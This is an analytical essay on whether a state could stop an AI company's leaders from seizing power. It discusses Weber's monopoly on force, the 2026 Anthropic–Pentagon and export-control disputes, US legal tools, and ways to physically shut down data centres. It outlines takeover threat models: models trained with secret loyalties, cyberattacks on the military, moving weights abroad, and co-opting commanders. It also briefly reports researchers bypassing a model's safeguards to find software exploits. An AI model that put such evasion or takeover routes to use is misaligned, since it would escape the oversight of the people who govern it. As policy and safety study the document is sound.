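# Could an AI company seize power while the state holds the monopoly on force?

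## What is the argument that a state could always stop an AI company?

Some researchers worry that the leaders of an AI company could use very capable AI to take control of a country. A common answer is that the state would stop them first, by force if necessary. AI companies are private firms whose offices, computers and staff are on territory where a state controls the army, police and courts.

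The argument draws on the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state. He thought it impossible to define the state by its aims, so he defined it by its means. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) described the state as a group of people who successfully claim "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a particular territory.

The state's monopoly is on the right to use force, since criminals use force too. A guard at a data centre, for example, may carry a gun only because the law allows it. The monopoly also ends at the border, so a company that moves its computers abroad puts them under another state's monopoly. Under Weber's definition, a state must also succeed in its claim to the monopoly. If a private army can defy a government with impunity, that government is no longer a state in that place. The sceptical argument therefore needs more than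 the definition to show that a state would win a contest with a company, because a government fits the definition only as long as it keeps winning such contests.

Weber added that force is neither the normal nor the only means of the state. Most firms obey the law without the state using force against them. But when a ruler does need force, Weber argued, he depends on a staff that obeys him and on the material goods that violence requires. The staff obey partly because they think the ruler is legitimate and partly because they want pay and honour and fear losing them. An AI company might interfere with either the staff's obedience or the supply of material goods.

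### The company and the power grab

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Each model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. The chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models are called compute. The difference between weights and compute matters to anyone planning a raid, because weights are a file that people can copy and send, while compute fills buildings and draws power from a grid.

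A power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state by a small group, here the leaders of an AI company. Lobbying and getting very rich do not count. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised one version in which a company's AI pulls far ahead of all others and its executives come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. A president who uses AI to escape the control of the courts and legislature is a separate danger, as is an AI system that acts against everyone, including its makers.

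Against a power grab the state has a coercive response, meaning whatever it does to make the company submit, from legal orders and arrests to the seizure of sites and military attack. For that response to work, five things have to be true:

1. The state notices in time.
2. Its leaders decide to act.
3. Its forces obey.
4. The force reaches its target.
5. The company cannot recover.

The sceptical argument is best read as assuming that the state notices the company's attempt to seize power. The argument is about the state's strength, and a state cannot use its army, however strong, against an attempt it never learns of.

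The decision to act is difficult because leaders have to agree that they are seeing a power grab and not an aggressive business plan, and then be willing to move against a firm that may be valuable to them. Obedience is required from soldiers and police, from the officials and technicians who carry out orders, and, as armed forces automate, from machines. Reach means physical access to the people to be arrested, the buildings to be entered and the cables to be cut. Recovery matters because a successful raid may only delay the company if somebody has a second copy of the weights and a second set of computers.

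The argument that a state could *always* stop an AI company works only if all five steps hold every time, whereas a state could *usually* stop one even if a step occasionally failed.

### Who makes the argument, and why

Several recent statements of the argument date from 2026, and two of the best known were prompted by a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use of the company's models. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, made the argument in *Anthropic and Alignment*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he wrote, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company".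 He saw two possible outcomes. Anthropic could accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the President, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson wanted Anthropic to give way, though he acknowledged that the models of early 2026 came nowhere near rivalling the US military.

This argument gives a good account of why a state would want to stop an AI company, but it doesn't prove that the state would succeed. Thompson noted that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea already has nuclear weapons. A company that already held power on a nuclear scale would be in North Korea's position. As a company became more dangerous, the state would have more reason to stop it but would find it harder to do so. The analogy therefore gives a state a strong reason to act early, but much less assurance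 of success if it acts late.

The economics writer Noah Smith agreed with Thompson and put the point in Weber's terms. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he argued that if a private militia can defeat the state, the state can no longer make laws or keep anyone safe. American law lets a citizen own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. A nuclear bomb would not let its owner defeat the US military, but it would let him destroy a city. Smith expects frontier AI to become a weapon of that class. He concluded that AI companies must either submit to the state's monopoly on force or try to overthrow it, with "simply no third option", and he recommended submission.

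Smith takes the possibility of a company power grab seriously, though people sometimes cite him as a sceptic. He described a future in which Amodei or a handful of chief executives rule the planet through superintelligent AI, while governments survive as "legacy" organisations. He thinks states will try to seize control of frontier AI because that future is possible. Neither he nor Thompson shows that states would succeed.

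A commenter on Noahpinion made the argument most plainly, writing that AI is no more a weapon than the chips in a phone are, and that Amodei could not become a dictator without physical weapons. If he tried, "the military can just cut the power lines to his data centers." The commenter added that the heads of large arms manufacturers have long had leverage over the government and have used it, at worst, to extract extra billions. This is reasonable for AI as it stands in late 2026. Someone replied that the comment was probably already wrong and would certainly be wrong soon, since an agent that can crash cars or blow up a gas plant on request is a weapon. That may be so, but to rebut the commenter's point, one has to explain how software could keep an army away from a substation, or how the company could operate without it.

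Addressing AI researchers in *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State*, the pseudonymous testdrivenzen complained that they picture the future as a game between companies and overlook governments, and that many join the company they consider most responsible to help it win. But by the researchers' own account, winning would mean preventing everyone else on Earth from building dangerous AI. That would require control over every government, and testdrivenzen asked why governments would allow it. The question is fair, but it mostly concerns whether governments would decide to act, and a government determined to stop a takeover might still fail.

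### Can, may and should

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has spent years calling for more government oversight of AI, objected to Thompson's claim that "might still makes right". Wiblin (2026) was willing to accept at least most of the forecast that powerful governments crush companies that defy them. He criticized Thompson for moving from that forecast to a conclusion about what everyone else ought to accept, since a predictable action can still be wrong or unlawful.

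Readers had the same argument under Smith's post. One rejected the appeal to force, arguing that in a country of laws, due process and property rights bind the state, whatever monopoly it holds in theory. Smith's side answered that states never willingly give up the monopoly. They were addressing different questions, since the first reader meant what a government may do and Smith's side meant what it would do. Someone can consistently believe that the US government could shut down any AI company within a week and that doing so would nearly always be wrong.

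The sceptical argument depends only on the claim that the state is able and willing to stop the company. Law and morality still matter, though, because they affect obedience. If Weber was right that staff obey partly because they believe the person giving orders is legitimate, then soldiers and officials are less likely to carry out an order that looks lawless, and a state that ignores whether it should stop a company may weaken its ability to do so.

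### What the worried side concedes

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case that AI could help a small group seize a state, but it also states the sceptical view clearly. They accept that anyone who tried to raise a private army today "would be noticed and shut down" long before the army could challenge a national one. They reason that building military force takes many people a long time, so the effort is visible and some of those people will talk. They say that all the dangers they describe depend on AI far more advanced than the systems available when they published in April 2025.

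They do not concede this for AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons research, strategy and hacking, and that can also run robots able to replace soldiers and factory workers. No such AI exists in late 2026. If it did, they argue, a single project could put more thinking into military research in months than the rest of the world manages in a decade, and could build what it designed without hiring anyone who might report it.

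Both camps think a company would lose today, partly because it needs human workers and the state can do without its product. They disagree about whether those conditions are permanent. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher on the worried side, notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading companies have stayed within a few months of one another. She fears that once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap between one developer's best model and everyone else's. The police and army might then have to rely on that company, or it might keep its best systems to itself and design weapons that threaten the US military.

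### How strong is a chain of five?

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that each of the five conditions has a 95% chance of holding and that they are independent, so the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the others hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.95^5, or about 77%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 59%. Being confident in each condition therefore doesn't justify the claim that a state could always stop an AI company.

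The sceptic can reasonably reply that states try again. If a court order fails, the state can raid the company, and if the raid fails, it can impose a blockade. If each attempt has a 59% chance of success and the attempts are independent, all three fail only 7% of the time (0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41), so the state wins 93% of the time.

Both sums assume independence, but a large capability lead would break that assumption. The same AI could hide what the company is doing, give its leaders better political advice than the government gets, place disloyal software in the army, break into the army's networks and rebuild after a raid. Forethought similarly argues that exclusive access to the best AI worsens the other dangers on its list, so the total risk is higher than it would be if they were independent.

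Suppose there is a one in five chance that the company has such a lead, and that each condition holds 60% of the time with the lead and 97.5% of the time without it. The average for each condition is still 90%.

| Invented assumption | One attempt succeeds | At least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Each condition 95%, independent | 77% | 99% |
| Each condition 90%, independent | 59% | 93% |
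| Each condition 90% on average, one chance in five of a large lead | 72% | 84% |
| The large lead is a fact | 8% | 22% |

The shared cause improves the state's odds on a single attempt, because the failures cluster together instead of spreading over many cases, but it makes trying again much less useful. Nearly all of the remaining 16% of failures occur in the scenario where the company has the lead, and there a third attempt faces the same obstacles as the first.

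A company would also have to succeed at several steps to seize power, which makes its overall chance lower than its chance at any one step. Daniel Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, asked Davidson in August 2025 how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. Davidson said 10%, a figure he called "very made up" and which covers coups by presidents as well as companies. He reached it by supposing that a couple of the necessary steps, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the technical plan then working, might each have a chance of about 40%. He also thought a company faced higher technical hurdles than a president, who can act openly and claim authority for it. He said a government that tried could probably gain a lot of control over the companies' AI through its "default monopoly on force".

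### How a company might answer force

Anyone who believes that a much stronger AI company could survive a coercive response by the state has to explain which step in that response would fail. The proposed explanations differ considerably in how capable the technology would have to be.

A company with no weapons of its own might still weaken the state's force through cyberattacks that stop orders from arriving or weapons from working. It might also take control of that force if the army and police come to rely on its models. The worry is that these models could have a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition, instilled by training, to serve one person or group while appearing to serve their users.

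A company might deter the state from using force against it. If enough of the economy depends on the company's models, leaders may judge that punishing it would do more harm than good. Or the company might win over the people who command the force, who would then not use it against the company, or would use it in the company's favour. People have won over commanders for a very long time, and doing so requires less from AI than anything else on the list.

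Escape means putting model weights and compute on territory where the state cannot enforce its laws, which makes the company harder to reach and helps it recover. The last possibility is to outgrow the state by building an industrial base so large that the company could turn it into an army when challenged. At the extreme, this would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. Companies are far from that size. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the largest national economy accounts for no more than a quarter of world output, and no company accounts for even 1%.

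## What can a government legally do to an AI company?

A government usually starts coercing a company with paperwork. In 2026 the US government used several kinds against Anthropic, which left a record of how the milder tools work. The evidence on the harsher tools comes mostly from statutes and older court cases.

| Tool, mildest first | What it permits | Who triggers it | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
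| Procurement ban | Agencies stop buying the company's products | Agency heads or the president | Same day |
| Supply chain risk designation | The Pentagon keeps a product out of its systems and its contractors' work on them | The Secretary of War | On notice to the company |
| Export controls | The company needs a licence before foreigners get the product | The Commerce Department | Hours |
| Defense Production Act | The government's orders go first, and the supplier must fill them | The president, through departments | Days to weeks |
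| Emergency powers | Freezing deals that involve foreigners, or closing communications facilities in wartime | The president, by declaration | Same day |
| Criminal arrest | Taking individuals into custody | Prosecutors or federal agents, usually with a judge's warrant | Hours, once there is evidence |
| Seizure of property | Taking servers, money or buildings | Prosecutors, with a judge's warrant | Hours to take, months to litigate |

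### The Pentagon dispute

The government, like any customer, may stop buying from an AI company, and Anthropic never argued otherwise. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude, the company's AI model. The agreement at stake was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion by June, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so the whole agreement was worth about 0.02% of that. Losing it was little threat to Anthropic, so the Pentagon turned to a stronger measure.

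Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. It would not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought the model could not yet do reliably, or for mass surveillance of Americans, which it thought existing law had not anticipated.

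On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that its product endangers national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

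Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The ban on contractors went well beyond what the government later defended in court. According to the legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Judge Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

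The Pentagon had issued two designations under two statutes, so Anthropic sued twice. Lin's case concerned section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. She provisionally blocked that designation on 26 March, 27 days after the announcement, and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing the company for criticising it. She also found that it had given Anthropic no chance to respond before penalising it, and had gone beyond what section 3252 allows. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. MeriTalk reported that Lin's ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

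The second designation rested on section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explained that a company that receives notice under that act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war.

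On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). It held that a designation under the 2018 act depends on what a company does and doesn't require a bad motive. On speech, the judges found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it thought essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic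 risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' Pentagon work, but they don't let it force contractors to boycott Anthropic altogether. The government appealed Lin's provisional order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (Anthropic, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case with all the court's judges, and that request was still pending in mid-November.

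Anthropic's victory in California didn't save its military business. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers. But the government never came close to destroying the company. Lin noted that by August, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model.

### The export-control order of June 2026

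Export controls hurt a company more because they affect all its customers. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

Within days the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign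 military intelligence* (2026) reported that, according to a person close to Anthropic, the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He wrote that, "until further notice", the company needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Giving access to foreigners inside the United States, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees, counted as an export. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

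Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so late that night it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it complied.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked him in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether, among other things, he had skipped a consultation that the statute requires. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US, claiming "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

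Meanwhile, Anthropic's technical staff negotiated, and they trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, though he kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

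After a little over two weeks of pressure, the government lifted the controls on conditions that gave it a continuing say in what Anthropic releases. In the letter quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring the licences back if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most advanced models and a share of its compute for government testing.

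### Was the order lawful?

Commerce could act that quickly because it used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for something it could previously export without one. Commerce doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first. It had already used such letters fairly regularly to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explained. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

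Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also allow it to require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get hold of it.

Both powers were a stretch. People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had advised that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill to extend the law to remote access was still before Congress. The second power concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to all foreigners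 worldwide.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the Commerce Department might argue that access to a model is an export. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, so access might amount to handing over the technology. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled form of a program isn't an export, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that laborious route to the source code doesn't make sharing the program an export, it is hard to see why the ability to copy a model by questioning it should make access one.

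Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who thought the supply chain designation legally dubious, found this order at least plausible on its face. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) also argues that controls on the weights themselves would be the easiest to justify, but would mainly shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem.

A legally doubtful letter shut down an Anthropic product worldwide within hours, without any police being sent. That is good evidence for the sceptical argument, at least for AI in late 2026. But Anthropic had a great deal to lose by disobeying: it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, its staff risked prosecution, and it wanted its product back on the market. These concerns would matter little to executives who expected to be running the country within the year.

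Lutnick's order also restricted only who could have the models, and nothing in his letter stopped Anthropic's American employees from running them or training better ones. An export ban wouldn't hinder a power grab by a company that kept its best systems to itself, a scenario Ajeya Cotra fears, and might even give the company an excuse for keeping them.

Amodei wants the government to have a clearer power. Days before the letter arrived, he wrote that it should be able "to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary or politically biased decisions. Kessler seemed content with his existing powers. When a congressman asked how he could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the senior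 Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use in February, became law in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities as needed for defence. The Pentagon routinely places priority orders under the act.

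The act probably could not have forced Anthropic to remove Claude's limits. Commerce's rules for priority orders normally let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without the two limits was a product it had never sold, or that the limits were among its regular terms. The Pentagon could have answered that it wanted the same software under a different contract. Wilful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, and the prison term would deter executives far more than the fine.

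The act is also designed to make companies supply goods, but in a power grab the government would want the company to stop. A president might be able to use the allocation power to direct scarce chips or data-centre capacity to other users, though nobody has tested that reading against an AI developer.

Emergency powers are broader but just as poorly suited to use against an AI company. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. *Harvard Law Review* described the act as an even weaker basis for the June order than export law, partly because it protects the exchange of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The act would be a weaker basis still for action against American executives plotting at home with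 American money.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks closer to what a worried president would want. Once the president proclaims a state or threat of war, he can close facilities for wire communication and have their equipment removed. Lawyers could dispute whether a data centre is such a facility and whether a company can create a threat of war, but the president could shut the data centre down before those disputes were resolved.

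### Arrest and seizure

The law would be much simpler if a company openly tried to overthrow the government. Seditious conspiracy, an agreement between two or more people to overthrow the US government by force, carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a wilful breach of export controls. Federal agents can get a warrant by showing a judge probable cause, and they can arrest someone in a public place for a serious crime without a warrant.

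Seditious conspiracy requires force, which a careful plotter might avoid. Suppose executives planted a secret loyalty in software that the army used, and waited. Prosecutors would first have to find the loyalty, and would then probably have to charge the executives with fraud or computer crimes. An arrested executive also sees a judge promptly, and the judge may release him until trial.

A search warrant lets agents take or copy servers that hold evidence, and prosecutors can ask a court to freeze money connected with a crime. The owner can challenge both in court afterwards. If resistance makes it impractical to enforce federal law through the courts, the president can send in soldiers under the Insurrection Act without a judge's prior approval, but must first publicly order those resisting to disperse.

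### What courts can slow

The leading case on the limits of a president's power to seize private companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman the power to do this. Congress had provided a slower procedure for taking property, but Truman's lawyers considered it too cumbersome for the crisis.

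Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

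On Jackson's scale, a president who seized a frontier developer's data centres simply because its models looked dangerous would have a weak legal case unless Congress had passed a law allowing it. The June order is harder to place because its legal basis depends on whether export law covers remote access. If it does, Congress had authorised Lutnick to act, and if it doesn't, he was using a power that Congress was still deciding whether to grant.

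None of this would do much to protect a company in open revolt. Congress has authorised arrests for sedition and, in the Insurrection Act, the use of troops, so the president's power would be at its strongest under Jackson's framework. Courts can also refuse to hear appeals from fugitives, and a company that ignores court orders would struggle to get a court to enforce one in its favour. The steel companies that won in *Youngstown*, by contrast, had handed over their mills and gone to court.

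Legal action is difficult before any revolt, when the state is still stronger than the company but has the least evidence to show a judge. A company that planned to seize power would have good reason to look law-abiding until it was ready. It would obey small orders, challenge large ones in court, and describe each as political persecution, which Lin found is sometimes true.

Anthropic waited 27 days for its first court order against the Pentagon. With AI as it stands in late 2026, a delay that long would not bring a company close to defeating an army, but it could in Forethought's scenario of far more advanced AI. If six months of the company's military research equalled a decade of everyone else's, 27 days of its research would equal about a year and a half of theirs.

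But judges in 2026 gave the executive a lot of freedom to act. The designation under the 2018 act stayed in force throughout the litigation, and the export order stayed in force until Lutnick relaxed it himself. Truman also held the steel mills for nearly all of the 55 days before he lost. American courts are better at making a government return something than at stopping it from taking it, and a government facing a real power grab would gladly accept that.

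### China and the European Union

China's government has fewer such obstacles. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering generative AI services to the public if those services could sway opinion. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to assist with intelligence work. The courts answer to the Communist Party, so a Chinese developer could not expect a judge to overturn a national security order the way Lin did.

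The European Union has clear regulatory powers but no army or police force of its own, so it depends on member states for arrests and raids. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU could not, however, keep an American model available to Europeans. When Lutnick's letter cut Europeans off from Fable 5, the Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

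## How would a state physically shut an AI company down?

Anthropic switched off its own models when Lutnick's letter arrived in June. A company trying to seize power would presumably ignore such a letter, and the government would have to physically shut down the data centres where the models run. The commenter on Noahpinion who wanted the army to cut the power lines assumed this would be easy. That is mostly right for AI in late 2026, though data centres also depend on things other than electricity.

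### What a data centre needs

Cutting the electricity stops a data centre fastest. Most large sites buy power from a utility, which can disconnect them at the substation. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires large new users to accept disconnection in a grid emergency. It is meant to prevent blackouts, but the same equipment would work on a company in revolt. When grid power fails, batteries take over for a few minutes while diesel generators start, typically with enough fuel for a day or two. Some developers also generate power on site. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has run gas turbines at its Memphis data centres, so a government might have to shut off the gas pipeline too.

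A state could shut down an AI company's chips by stopping their cooling. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and without cooling they slow down and then switch themselves off within minutes, usually undamaged. The operator controls the pumps and chillers, so the state would have to enter the site or hack the equipment to stop them. Closing the water mains is less reliable because many newer sites recirculate the same liquid.

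Telecoms companies control most of the fibre-optic cables. Cutting them immediately stops customers from using the model and executives elsewhere from giving it instructions. But the machines keep running, and people inside the building could go on using the model or training the next one. A satellite dish would restore a slow connection, which is enough for text.

A data center needs technicians and spare parts to keep running at full capacity for weeks or months. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults. Software restarted the training in nearly every case, but technicians still have to replace broken parts. If police kept them out, the site would gradually lose capacity. Robots could remove that weakness if they could do all the repairs, but no developer has such robots as of late 2026. Washington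 could also stop Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, from supplying the company, although a developer with a large stock of chips could carry on for months.

### Few sites, and easy to find

The largest AI data centres are too big to hide. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks 99 of them using satellite images, building permits and company statements. In its newest figures, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest, at 1,246 megawatts (MW) for the computing hardware alone. New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, is second at 1,037 MW. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns, is third at 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

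These figures change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 in second place at 946 MW. The figures are also estimates, and Epoch expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. A government could get more accurate figures by asking the utility for its meter readings.

A government could quickly find the huge sites best suited to training a frontier model, but would have more trouble finding every building able to run a finished one. The five largest sites account for 28% of the power capacity that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* estimated that all its tracked sites together held only about 26% of global AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. The rest was in places Epoch doesn't track, many of them probably smaller.

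To shut down one AI company, a state would need to reach only the sites that company uses, and other companies often own them. Besides Amazon's New Carlisle site, Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, according to Epoch AI. The government could cut off much of Anthropic's compute by telling Amazon and SpaceXAI, a competitor of Anthropic's, to stop providing it. People at those companies would have little reason to risk prison to protect Anthropic's executives. If the government wanted to stop SpaceXAI from using Colossus 2, it would have to deal with SpaceXAI itself, which owns the site.

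### From a police raid to a missile

The physical measures differ in how much they destroy and how easily the state can reverse them.

| Measure | What the company loses | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Police raid with arrests | Its leaders and control of the buildings | Chips and data, plus any site the police haven't reached |
| Cutting the network | Customers and remote control | The machines, which keep computing |
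| Cutting grid power and on-site generation | All computing at the site | Chips and stored data, ready to restart |
| Removing the chips | The site's compute | The building and its power supply |
| Cyber sabotage | Code, training progress or cooling | Most hardware and any offline copies |
| Missile or drone strike | Buildings, chips and possibly lives | Other sites and copies of the weights |
| Regional blackout | Computing across a whole area | Most hardware, and sites with their own generators |

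A government would have good reason to start with a raid and a power cut, because it could return the buildings and restore the electricity if it was wrong about the company. A raid also preserves evidence, including the model, which investigators could test for a secret loyalty. A missile strike might destroy that evidence and still leave a copy of the weights in another city.

A military strike on a data centre in the state's own territory makes sense mainly if armed guards hold off the police or if the state has only minutes to act. Neither is likely with AI in late 2026. A data centre's guards and fences can delay a burglar, but they can't hold off a determined police force or an army.

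### The attacks in the Gulf

Data centres have already come under military attack. On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's computer-rental division. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Amazon described structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that Iran said it had targeted Amazon's sites because they did work for the US military.

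AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", clusters of data centres far enough apart that one accident shouldn't disable them all. The strikes took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline. Kahn (2026), an editor at Fortune, reported outages in banking and payments.

Emergency crews switched off both the main power and the generators at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). AWS then had to wait for the local authorities' permission to turn the power back on, Tom's Hardware reported.

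Recovery took far longer than the first reports suggested. Two days after the strikes, AWS reported progress in the Emirates but warned that repairs would be slow. In April a second zone failed in Bahrain, and the whole region there became unavailable. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the Emirati zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers lost data permanently.

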